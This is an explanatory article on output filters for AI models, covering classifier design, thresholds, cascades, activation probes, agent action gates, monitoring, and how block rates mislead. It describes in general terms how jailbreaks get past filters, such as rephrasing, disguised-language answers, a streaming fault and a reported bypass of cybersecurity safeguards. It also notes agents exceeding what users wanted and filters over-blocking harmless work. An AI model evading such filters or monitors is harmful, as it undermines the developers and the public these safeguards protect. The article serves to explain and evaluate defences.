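# Output Filters on AI Systems: How They Work, How They Fail and What Their Block Rates Show

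## What an output filter is and how it is scored

An output filter checks what an AI model writes and blocks text it classifies as dangerous before that text reaches anyone. These models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, which write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train the models to decline certain requests, and a filter is a separate safeguard on top of that training. It is usually a classifier, a program that sorts text into harmful and harmless and is often itself an AI model. Many filters also check the user's request, so the term "output filter" covers any check outside the model's trained behaviour that can stop a request, an output or both. The underlying model is the model without any filter. Users of a commercial chatbot normally interact with the guarded system, which is the model together with its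 filters.

Output filters go by several names. They are sometimes called "firewalls", a term from network security, because they sit between the model and the outside world. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), a survey of safeguards that the forum's member AI companies use or study, mentions Meta's Llama Firewall, which combines several detection methods to monitor AI agents. Another name is "preprocessing filter", since the filter processes the output before it reaches the outside world, though some authors use "preprocessing" only for checks on the input. Research papers often use "guardrail" or "guard".

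### Why developers use filters, and against what

Training alone has not stopped people from getting harmful help out of models. A jailbreak is a way of asking that gets such help from a system meant to withhold it, and a universal jailbreak works on most or all harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts worked on the company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it had no filter. The Frontier Model Forum's explanation is that safety training changes a model's surface behavior but leaves its abilities intact. A model that declines a plain request may comply when the same request is rephrased or split into small steps, and further training on a few dozen harmful examples can completely undo the safety training. Stronger safety training also makes the model start to decline ordinary medical questions.

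Filters are also easier to change. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the research paper behind Anthropic's test, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote rules in ordinary language for which content to permit and which to restrict, then had a model generate training examples from them. When a new danger appears, the developer edits the rules and retrains the classifier without changing the model it filters. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner lets the company update its safety policies in production faster than it could retrain a classifier, and new models often launch under stricter policies that OpenAI adjusts later.

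Anthropic took a similar approach in 2026 with Claude Fable 5. According to the model's system card (Anthropic, 2026), the company released one underlying model in two forms, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, and gave Fable 5 additional safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The biology classifier was very broad at first. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* argues that this let people use the model while research on a narrower classifier continued, when the alternative was to hold the model back.

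A few harms on the list are graver than the rest. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and cyberattacks as the main concerns about extreme misuse by non-state actors. The CBRN worry is that a model could guide an untrained person through work that used to require an expert. Cyberattacks have become more pressing during 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Anthropic lists ransomware and wipers (programs that destroy data) among the uses that Fable 5's classifiers should always block. Child sexual abuse material is an older target with its own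 tools. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, a specialised classifier from the organisation Thorn, and blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation.

### One request, from arrival to delivery

A guarded chatbot can use an input classifier to score a user's question for harmfulness before the model receives it. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) gives the simplest rule for using this score. The system blocks a request x if its score p(x) ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold, and otherwise sends it to the model.

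If the request passes, the model responds with an answer or a refusal, and an output classifier checks the text as it appears. In the system of Sharma and colleagues, the classifier gives a new score after every token, estimating from the text so far whether the complete answer will be harmful. If a score exceeds the threshold, the system stops the stream, and the user keeps only the text already shown. Otherwise, the user receives the whole answer.

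Chat products show text while the model is still writing it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a paper on a filter for streamed answers, points out that if the filter checks only the finished answer, which would be simpler, the user may already have read the harmful part. The software around the classifier must also stop the stream once an answer is flagged. When Sharma and colleagues offered outsiders money to attack a prototype, one report looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a fault in the surrounding software, which kept delivering up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

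Checking the request and checking the answer each catch harm that the other can miss. *HaloGuard 2.0* notes that some requests look acceptable by themselves and the harm shows only in the answer, as when a conversation escalates slowly over many turns or a role-play drifts. Conversely, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could get a model to answer in disguised language that looks harmless to anyone who has not seen the request. They addressed this with an exchange classifier, a filter that judges the output together with the request that led to it.

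Some systems check only some answers. The Jev study also tried a tiered arrangement with two cut-offs, in which the system blocks high-scoring requests, lets low-scoring ones through without checking the answers, and reviews answers only to requests in the middle band. With cut-offs at 0.30 and 0.90, the output check would have read 79 of the 774 answers that the model gave with no filter in place. Another 214 would have gone out unread, and the input check would have blocked the requests behind the remaining 481. The output check saw the answer but not the request, so it had the blind spot that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

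### Refusals, gates and monitors

A refusal is a response in which the underlying model declines to help, while a block comes from the filter. Users may hardly notice the difference, and the literature often counts both as refusals. When Sharma and colleagues report a rise in the "refusal rate" on real traffic, they mean refusals by the whole guarded system, including the filter. Their best-known result, that the guarded system refused over 95% of the 10,000 jailbreak attempts, also combines the two. The model alone would have refused about one in seven. The Jev study counts them separately. Its target model refused 196 of 970 prompts on its own, and those refusals did not go through output review.

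A case from autumn 2026 shows why it matters to record whether a model was tested with its filters on. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes tests of several variants of the same OpenAI model before release, some with the filters switched off. On a set of requests about evading biological screening, every variant with full safeguards refused every request, while an early variant without the filters rarely refused. A tester with access only to the guarded system would have seen nothing wrong. OpenAI then supplied a new variant that refused every request in the set, with or without the filters.

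AI agents can send e-mails, delete files and buy things as well as write, and a filter placed before such an action is called a gate. The simplest gate is a rule that a human must approve the action. An automatic gate has to judge actions instead of prose, and a classifier that works on one may do badly on the other. *Parallax* (2026) reports that its gate, at the strictest setting, blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions in a test. Fourteen of those blocks came from a classifier trained to spot prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in text that an agent reads. The classifier mistook ordinary file operations, e-mails and web requests for attacks. At the default setting, the gate passes the error-prone types of action to a second check that looks at the context, and it blocked none of the 50.

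Monitoring differs from both in its timing because it looks for trouble without holding up the model's actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a system for models in training and testing. Detectors follow the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which should raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, the company pages its staff, who have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the work. The system does not prevent what the model does in that hour. But a monitor can examine a long series of actions at once, and the Frontier Model Forum adds that stored logs let developers find patterns that real-time checks missed.

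The same detector can be used for both monitoring and blocking. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic sorts cyber-related prompts to Fable 5 into those it allows, monitors or blocks. Developers may also end the session, send the case to a human reviewer or, in extreme cases, contact the police. The number of flags therefore does not always equal the number of blocks.

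### Scores, thresholds and the basic rates

A classifier produces a number, often between 0 and 1, and the developer picks a threshold that turns that number into a decision. An invented example shows the effect of this choice. The same filter runs at three thresholds over 1,000 exchanges, each a request with its answer, of which 20 are truly dangerous and 980 are harmless.

| | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
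|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous exchanges blocked (of 20) | 19 | 16 | 10 |
| Harmless exchanges blocked (of 980) | 196 | 49 | 10 |
| All exchanges blocked (of 1,000) | 215 | 65 | 20 |
| Base rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| False-block rate | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Precision | 9% | 25% | 50% |
| Block rate | 21.5% | 6.5% | 2% |

The base rate is the share of all exchanges that are dangerous, here 20 in 1,000. The catch rate, which research papers call recall, is the share of dangerous exchanges that the filter stops, 16 of 20 in the middle column. The false-block rate (in papers, the false-positive rate) is the share of harmless exchanges that it stops, 49 of 980. Precision is the share of blocked exchanges that are dangerous, 16 of 65. The block rate is the share of a given set of exchanges that the filter stops, and it has no meaning unless the set is named.

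Raising the threshold can't make the filter block more exchanges of either kind, so the catch rate and the false-block rate fall or stay the same. Precision usually rises, though not always, because the exchanges with the highest scores are the most likely to be dangerous. The base rate doesn't change, because it depends only on the traffic. In the right-hand column, the block rate and the base rate are both 2%, yet half the blocked exchanges are harmless and half the dangerous ones get through.

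Real filters face the same trade-off. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that its guard for Russian and English, at its standard setting, flags 7.0% of harmless messages and misses 11.5% of harmful ones on a Russian test set. Within that 7.0% average, the false-positive rate ranges from 1.6% on plain requests to 56.3% on one group of model answers. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard tuned to step in early, which cut off 95.0% of harmful answers before they were complete, typically after about 7% of the text, but also cut off 28.5% of harmless ones.

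Developers often choose a threshold by setting a limit on false blocks and accepting the catch rate that results. In one of its comparisons, *TRACE* (2026) gives each method the threshold with the highest recall among those that keep the false-positive rate at or below 5% on a set of practice answers, then uses that threshold unchanged in the real test. Cunningham and colleagues were much stricter and set their thresholds so that the filter would stop 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot use. A target rate can be hard to hit exactly because some classifiers score almost everything near 0 or near 1, so moving the threshold between those extremes changes very little.

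A filter that checks text as it streams has more chances to go wrong. *SentGuard* (2026) checks an answer after each sentence and counts a harmless answer as a false block if any check raises a flag, so a twenty-sentence answer has to pass twenty checks. Timing also complicates the catch rate, because a simple tally counts a flag as a catch even if the dangerous sentence has already reached the user's screen.

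All these rates assume that somebody can tell which exchanges are dangerous, but the text alone doesn't always show this. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, observes that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. If a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker type the same sentence and get the same answer, a filter that reads only the text gives both exchanges the same score, so any threshold blocks both or allows both. Wybitul proposes using a classifier to sort each output into a risk category, such as advanced virology, and releasing it only to users whose verified credentials match.

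## How current filters are built

The best documented filter design is Anthropic's. Sharma and colleagues described it in January 2025, Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it a year later, and the company was still training filters from written rules in August 2026. The rebuilt version mostly addressed two problems with the 2025 design, which judged answers separately from the requests that prompted them and took a lot of compute to run.

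### From written rules to a trained classifier

Building a filter starts with written rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. In Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons example, the rules forbid acquiring, purifying and mass-producing restricted chemicals, and permit listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. A classifier trained only on forbidden material could easily learn to treat all chemistry as suspect, and Sharma and colleagues call the permitted categories essential for keeping false blocks down.

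The developers generate the training examples with a "helpful-only" model, which they have trained to answer every request, because an ordinary model would refuse to write much of the material. This model writes requests that cover the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model discards any refusals. Nobody has to label the examples by hand, because the developers know which category each one came from.

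To make the examples more varied, the developers translate and paraphrase them, change the surrounding instructions and add known jailbreak styles, alone or in combination. They also give a model descriptions of known jailbreaks and have it invent new ones. They add ordinary harmless material to reduce false blocks. Outside contractors supplied this material, so Anthropic did not use its customers' chats.

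The developers use this data to fine-tune (train further) a language model as the classifier. The first prototype was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as large as the model it guarded, and the later one used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. Sharma and colleagues also tried instructing a general model to act as a filter without further training, but the instructed filters cost more to run and stopped fewer jailbreaks. Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of variation generally raised the catch rate at a fixed limit on false blocks.

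The output classifier scores an unfinished answer after every token, but each training label applies to a whole answer. So the developers had to settle what counts as the prediction at token t. One candidate is the classifier's score at that token, sₜ. Another is the highest score up to that point, which fits real use better, because the system can't take back a stop once it has cut off the stream. But training on a running maximum can be unstable, since only the highest-scoring token teaches the classifier anything. Sharma and colleagues mixed the two:

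pₜ = (1 − ω) · sₜ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₜ)

Here ω starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 by the time training is three-quarters complete.

The biology filter on Claude Fable 5 went through the same steps again in the summer of 2026. According to Anthropic, staff rewrote the constitution with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, took comments from internal and external experts, produced new training data from the new rules and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it would still generally trigger on harmful requests and on dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends. The process took several weeks and cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in the company's tests.

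A revision can also tighten a filter. After Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier against that method within weeks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding. According to the same post, some false blocks are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to flag requests that are probably harmless but close to dangerous ones. It calls this band a safety margin, and made it much larger on Fable 5 than on any earlier model. The company reasons that many jailbreaks are narrow, so one that gets slightly past the boundary should unlock material from the margin rather than the most dangerous material.

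### Judging the answer beside the request

Some outputs look harmful only when read with the request, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first scores the request alone. Then, as the model writes, it scores the growing answer in batches of tokens, always reading it together with the request. The software stores its calculations for earlier text, so the classifier doesn't have to reprocess that text with each batch.

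The change needed no special training, because the developers found that their existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. They could have kept an output classifier as a further layer, but chose the simpler arrangement. When people tried to break both systems, they found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt in the new one. But that system cost 50% more to run, because a model the size of Haiku, rather than a smaller one, now read every answer.

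### A cheap check on everything, an expensive check on a little

Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade to reduce the computation needed. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes only those it flags to a larger classifier, which can block them.

A filter that blocks every exchange it flags has to flag sparingly, because each false flag denies a harmless user an answer. If the flag only sends the exchange to a better classifier, a false flag uses a little extra compute, and the user may never notice. The first stage can therefore use a low threshold and a fairly weak model. Anthropic's plain-language account, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, compares this handoff to passing a customer on to a manager. The developers set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their in-house tests, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage.

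Suppose the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange. The first stage is about a third of the size, so it uses about 0.33. Running the first stage on all traffic and the second on a tenth of it takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange, compared with 1 unit for running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for about 77% of the 0.43, which matches the share in the paper. Reducing the second stage's compute would therefore help very little.

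In a cascade, a dangerous exchange that scores below the first classifier's threshold never reaches the better classifier, so the cascade can't catch more dangerous exchanges than its first classifier does.

OpenAI also uses cascades, but its first stage differs from Anthropic's, which looks for jailbreak attempts. Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's biology safeguards as starting with a fast classifier that checks only whether the text concerns biology. Recognising a topic is presumably easier than detecting a jailbreak attempt, but this approach also sends harmless biology text, such as students' homework, to the second stage.

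### Probes on the model's own activations

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations. The model uses them to work out the next token and normally discards them afterwards. A linear probe is a very small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. At token t it calculates

pₜ = σ(W · ψₜ + b)

where ψₜ is the list of activations, W is an equally long list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. The sum inside the brackets, zₜ = W · ψₜ + b, is the logit. It can be any number, and the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns it into a probability between 0 and 1, with a logit of 0 giving one half. Cunningham and colleagues joined together the activations from all the layers of the model, and probes on fewer layers did worse.

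The probe adds almost no computation because it uses what the model has already computed. According to the paper, a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate model with only 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A single token with a very high score could cause the filter to block a harmless answer, so the developers average the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens during training. Suppose, for example, that fifteen tokens in the window have a logit of −2 and one has a logit of 8. The one high logit alone would give a 99.97% probability of harm, but the average of all sixteen is about −1.4, which gives 20%. In live use, the developers replace the window with a running average that favours recent tokens, because the software then has to store only one number.

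Half-written answers are harder to classify. Two answers might open with the same harmless paragraph on laboratory equipment, after which one gives dangerous instructions and the other stays harmless. In training, every token takes the label of its whole answer, so the shared paragraph is labeled "harmful" in one and "harmless" in the other. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a score of 0.5 throughout that paragraph, and a filter with a threshold below 0.5 would stop both answers before any dangerous text appeared.

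Cunningham and colleagues got around this by changing how much each token counts. Training works by reducing a quantity called the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. In their version, token t has the weight

aₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged logit and the sum runs over all scored positions in the exchange. The positions that the probe scores as most harmful dominate the loss. One with an averaged logit of −4 counts about 3,000 times less than one at 4, so the probe can score the opening paragraph as harmless at almost no penalty, even when the answer later turns dangerous. In an answer that is harmless throughout, the same weighting heavily penalises any confident alarm. That suits a filter for streamed text, where one false alarm is enough to end the answer. Averaging and weighting each improved the probe, and the two together worked best.

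On recorded attacks, the finished probe came close to the Haiku-sized classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining them worked better than using either alone, apparently because they make different mistakes. The production system uses the probe on every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too. The final score is a weighted sum of the two logits:

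z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The larger classifier doesn't simply have the last word, then. A strong alarm from the probe can outlast mild doubt from the classifier.

Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, since an attacker can shape a model's text more easily than its internal activations. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because the testers who found fewer weaknesses in the system with the probe than in its predecessors were attacking the whole system, not the probe alone. A practical drawback is that a probe depends on the activations of one particular model, so a new model needs a new probe. A company that rents a model through someone else's interface usually can't see the activations.

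### What the filters cost to run

Sharma and colleagues' two-classifier filter added 23.7% to the compute used by the model it guarded. Cunningham and colleagues then compared each later design with their own version of that filter.

| Design | What runs on the traffic | Computing cost of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Haiku 3.5 on requests, a smaller model on answers | 100 |
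| Exchange classifier | Haiku 3.5 on requests and answers | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | A small model on everything, Haiku 4.5 on about 10% | 27.8 |
| Production system | A probe on everything, Haiku 4.5 on about 5.5% | 3.5 |

The drop from 150 to 3.5 is the 40-fold cut the paper reports. Some of it came from ordinary engineering. The exchange classifier used 5.4 times as much compute as the cascade, but a factor of 3 came from updating the second-stage classifier, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the two-stage arrangement.

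Anthropic reports that the final filter adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the model it guards. That figure assumes traffic to Claude Opus 4, while the 23.7% figure is based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a less expensive model. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the same filter adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model.

### Filters that read a written policy

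A trained classifier can apply only the rules used to label its training data. Some filters instead receive the rules as text each time they run. One example is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in two sizes in October 2025 for anyone to download. An operator gives it a written policy and the content to check. The model reasons in words about whether the content breaks the policy, then gives a label. The operator can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

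This flexibility comes with a fair number of errors. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a hard test in which each model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it gave the right label under every one. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking, a much bigger general model, and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool of the same kind. Because one mistake under any policy fails the whole item, these scores don't mean that about half of single decisions are wrong. On two simpler moderation sets, the open models scored about 83% and 80% on F1, a measure that combines precision and catch rate.

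OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better, and recommends considering one for complex risks. Reasoning also takes time and computing power, so the company again uses a cascade, in which smaller, faster classifiers pick out the content worth assessing with Safety Reasoner. In some cases it also runs the reasoning alongside the answer so that the user doesn't have to wait. The system can still step in, but the user may already have read part of a bad answer.

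An operator can inspect the written reasoning when a label looks wrong. However, OpenAI did not train the reasoning text directly, and warns that it can contain invented material, including language that doesn't match the policy the model was given.

### Gates on agents' actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, combines the three usual kinds of gate: permission lists, automatic checks on actions and human approval. The automatic gate, called auto mode, became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026.

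In Claude Code's auto mode, a user's rules that forbid an action or require the agent to ask first apply before any classifier runs, according to Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how other actions are handled. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read and search files, run immediately, as do edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can review later through version control. Shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere go to a classifier. Many users have given the agent blanket permission to run code. Auto mode suspends these permissions because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

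When Anthropic wrote that account, the classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general model. It works from a written prompt, so it is another filter that reads its policy at run time. The prompt includes more than twenty default rules for blocking actions such as deleting data beyond recovery, sending it to outsiders and switching off logging. Users can add rules and list the servers and code repositories they trust.

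The software removes the agent's own explanations from the classifier's input so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the results of the agent's tools, because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. That leaves the user's messages and the agent's commands. Some useful context is lost as well. If the agent tries to delete a particular job, for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

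The check has two stages. The model first gives a one-word verdict under an instruction to err toward blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions flagged by that verdict. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick verdict alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4%. The developers also collected 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick verdict missed 6.6% of these and the full process missed 17%, which is a rough figure given the small sample. The full process misses more because the second stage makes the final decision and sometimes clears an action that the first rightly flagged. In most of the misses that the developers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

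When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task, so a false block does fairly little harm. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user. The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. A user who wants one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

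People who are asked for permission every time get used to clicking "approve". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. In an experiment, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks while the organisers swapped one permission request for a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate was about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working in a test environment and had less to lose than a developer with live systems, so a careful professional would probably do better. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems.

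### What happens after a flag

A chatbot's filter can stop the answer, but Anthropic and OpenAI have also used a gentler response, handing the request to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported at the launch of Fable 5 that the system passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation (training a new model on an existing model's outputs) to Claude Opus 4.8, which isn't capable enough to complete the dangerous ones. Biology requests later went to the newer Opus 5. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the same arrangement for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, where classifiers send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2.

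As with the cascade, the developer can use a much broader filter if a false flag only makes the answer somewhat worse than if it blocks the answer entirely. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 may search software for security flaws, but the filter redirects penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weak points), writing code to exploit a flaw, and scanning compiled programs for flaws. All of these are normal work for security professionals. However, the arrangement is only as safe as the weaker model, and fallback models are improving too.

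A flag can also lead to human review, which requires someone to store the conversation. Many business customers dislike this. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets 30 days of data retention as the default for Mythos models. A new scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, stores the data in the customer's own cloud, runs the automated monitoring there and by default leaves any human review to the customer. This should work against a rogue employee, but it is less clear what it does if the customer's own management is misusing the model.

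Developers can close the accounts of people who repeatedly seek forbidden help. After a single block, a person can rephrase the request and try again. Closing the account stops this unless they open another under a different name. It does little against organised groups. Anthropic says that companies copying its models through distillation often use thousands of fake accounts.

Verified access instead relaxes the filter for people who have proved their identity. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Fable 5.2, through one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. In February 2026, OpenAI began a similar scheme for security work, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). The scheme is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Individual members must verify their identity and use hardware security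 keys, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. The keys are a sensible precaution because a stolen account would come with a weaker filter. Applicants may also have to describe their organisation and planned defensive work, and OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* warns that approval is not automatic. Such schemes partly address Wybitul's point that the same sentence can come from a researcher or an attacker, because they base the decision on the person instead of the text.

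### Training the model to give partial answers

Developers can also train the model itself to give as much of an answer as is safe. OpenAI introduced this approach, which it calls "safe completions", with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier training had taught models to judge the request and then either help or refuse. The newer training rewards useful answers and penalises unsafe content, so a model can explain why two household chemicals are dangerous together without giving instructions for making the gas they produce.

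For a harmless user with an awkward question, a partial answer is better than a refusal or a stream that stops halfway. It also needs no second model, unlike a fallback to a weaker model, which still gives the user an answer but with less expertise. But a partial answer depends on the model's trained behaviour, which is what jailbreaks attack. Sharma and colleagues tried to train harmful behaviour away by using successful attacks as examples, but the training did not generalise reliably, for instance from ordinary text to code. That was one of their reasons for building a separate filter. OpenAI combined the two approaches on GPT-5.3-Codex by training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and leaving other suspicious traffic to classifiers.

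## What a block rate can and cannot mean

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran their production filter on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, meaning the filter scored exchanges without stopping any. It flagged 0.05% of them, or one in 2,000. That rate is a good estimate of how often the filter would interrupt users, but it is nearly useless for estimating how much danger the filter would stop, because dangerous exchanges are probably so rare that they hardly affect the rate.

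### Rare dangers in heavy traffic

The table compares two filters for a chatbot that has 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them dangerous. Both filters block 0.05% of the harmless exchanges, but the strong filter catches 95 of the dangerous ones and the weak filter catches 10. All the numbers are invented.

| | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous exchanges blocked (of 100) | 95 | 10 |
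| Harmless exchanges blocked (of 9,999,900) | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| All exchanges blocked | 5,095 | 5,010 |
| Block rate | 0.0510% | 0.0501% |
| Precision | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Dangerous exchanges let through | 5 | 90 |

The weak filter lets through 18 times as many dangerous exchanges as the strong one, but their daily block totals differ by only 85. Random variation would typically move a daily count of this size by about 70. Random variation matters less over a year, but even then the difference would vanish if the strong filter blocked 2% fewer harmless exchanges.

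With base rate b, catch rate c and false-block rate f, the general formula is

precision = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

When b is tiny, the false blocks, (1 − b)f, far outnumber the correct ones. Even a filter that caught every harmful exchange (c = 1) would have a precision of only 2% here. For half its blocks to be correct, the strong filter could wrongly block no more than about one harmless exchange in 100,000, instead of one in 2,000.

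Low precision can be acceptable. Someone who sends this chatbot 20 messages a day would have a message wrongly blocked about once every 100 days, and many people would accept that to stop 95 dangerous exchanges. Low precision becomes a problem when a person has to review every flag. At five minutes each, 5,095 flags take about 425 hours, or a full day's work for more than 50 reviewers.

A filter's precision on a test set doesn't carry over to live traffic, where a far smaller share of the material is harmful. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* reports an average precision (a summary of precision across all thresholds) of 0.997 on its 970 prompts, most of them harmful. On a set of 100 dangerous and 100 harmless exchanges, even the hypothetical strong filter would have a precision above 99.9%.

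Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is even less useful. The invented chatbot handles 99.999% of its traffic correctly with no filter, but only 99.95% with the strong filter. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found a related problem in real classifiers that can reason in words before giving a verdict. Reasoning tended to raise their accuracy, but when false positives were limited to 1%, they caught more of their targets without it. The paper notes that deployed classifiers often have to keep false positives below 1%. At exactly 1%, the invented chatbot would block 100,000 harmless exchanges a day.

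A flag rate can also fall a long way with no loss of protection. In November 2026, OpenAI released a new classifier for images of child sexual abuse. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that the company estimated the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool and still find roughly the same number of abusive ones. Flagged images were therefore about twice as likely to contain abuse. Someone who saw only the flag counts might have thought that the new tool was half as effective or that abuse had halved.

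Measuring the catch rate on live traffic is harder, because the operator has to find out what the filter missed. Reading random unblocked exchanges is impractical when dangerous ones are this rare. Reviewers would have to read about 77,000 exchanges behind the weak filter for an even chance of finding one of the 90 it missed, and about 1.4 million behind the strong filter. Operators can instead compare the filter with a better detector. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5's assessments of its own conversations flagged 78% of those that a stronger classifier flagged, though this figure leaves out any conversations that both missed. Operators can also plant exchanges that they know to be dangerous and count how many the filter stops, which gives a catch rate for exchanges like the planted ones.

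An average catch rate may hide a much lower rate for one group. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points to the results by racial group that OpenAI published for its new image classifier. The main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. If the first group made up a tenth of a test set and the signal caught 88% of the rest, the average would still be about 85%.

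### What the model refuses and what the filter blocks

The arithmetic changes when a tester sends only dangerous requests. Let h be the chance that the underlying model answers such a request harmfully, and r the share of those harmful answers that the filter catches. The model refuses a share 1 − h of the requests, the filter blocks the answers to a share hr, and harmful answers reach the tester for the remaining h(1 − r).

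Two invented systems, each facing 1,000 dangerous requests, have the same leak for very different reasons.

| | Cautious model, weak filter | Compliant model, strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful answer, h | 2% | 100% |
| Filter's catch rate, r | 50% | 99% |
| Requests the model refuses | 980 | 0 |
| Answers the filter blocks | 10 | 990 |
| Harmful answers that get through | 10 | 10 |
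| Harmful answers with the filter gone | 20 | 1,000 |

An outside tester would find that both systems stop 99% of dangerous requests, but the filter blocks 1% of those requests in the system with the cautious model and 99% in the other. If the filter fails, through a software fault or a jailbreak aimed at it, the share of dangerous requests that gets through doubles in the first system and grows a hundredfold in the second. The second system's higher block rate is partly due to a better filter, but mostly due to a model that refuses nothing. A high block rate on dangerous requests can therefore be a sign that the model's refusals are weak. SecureBio found a weakness of this kind when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra with some filters switched off.

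The split hr applies to filters that judge answers. A filter that reads requests before they reach the model also blocks many that the model would have refused, so its block rate on dangerous requests is r, however cautious the model is. The leak is still h(1 − r) if the model is no more likely to answer the requests the filter misses than the ones it blocks.

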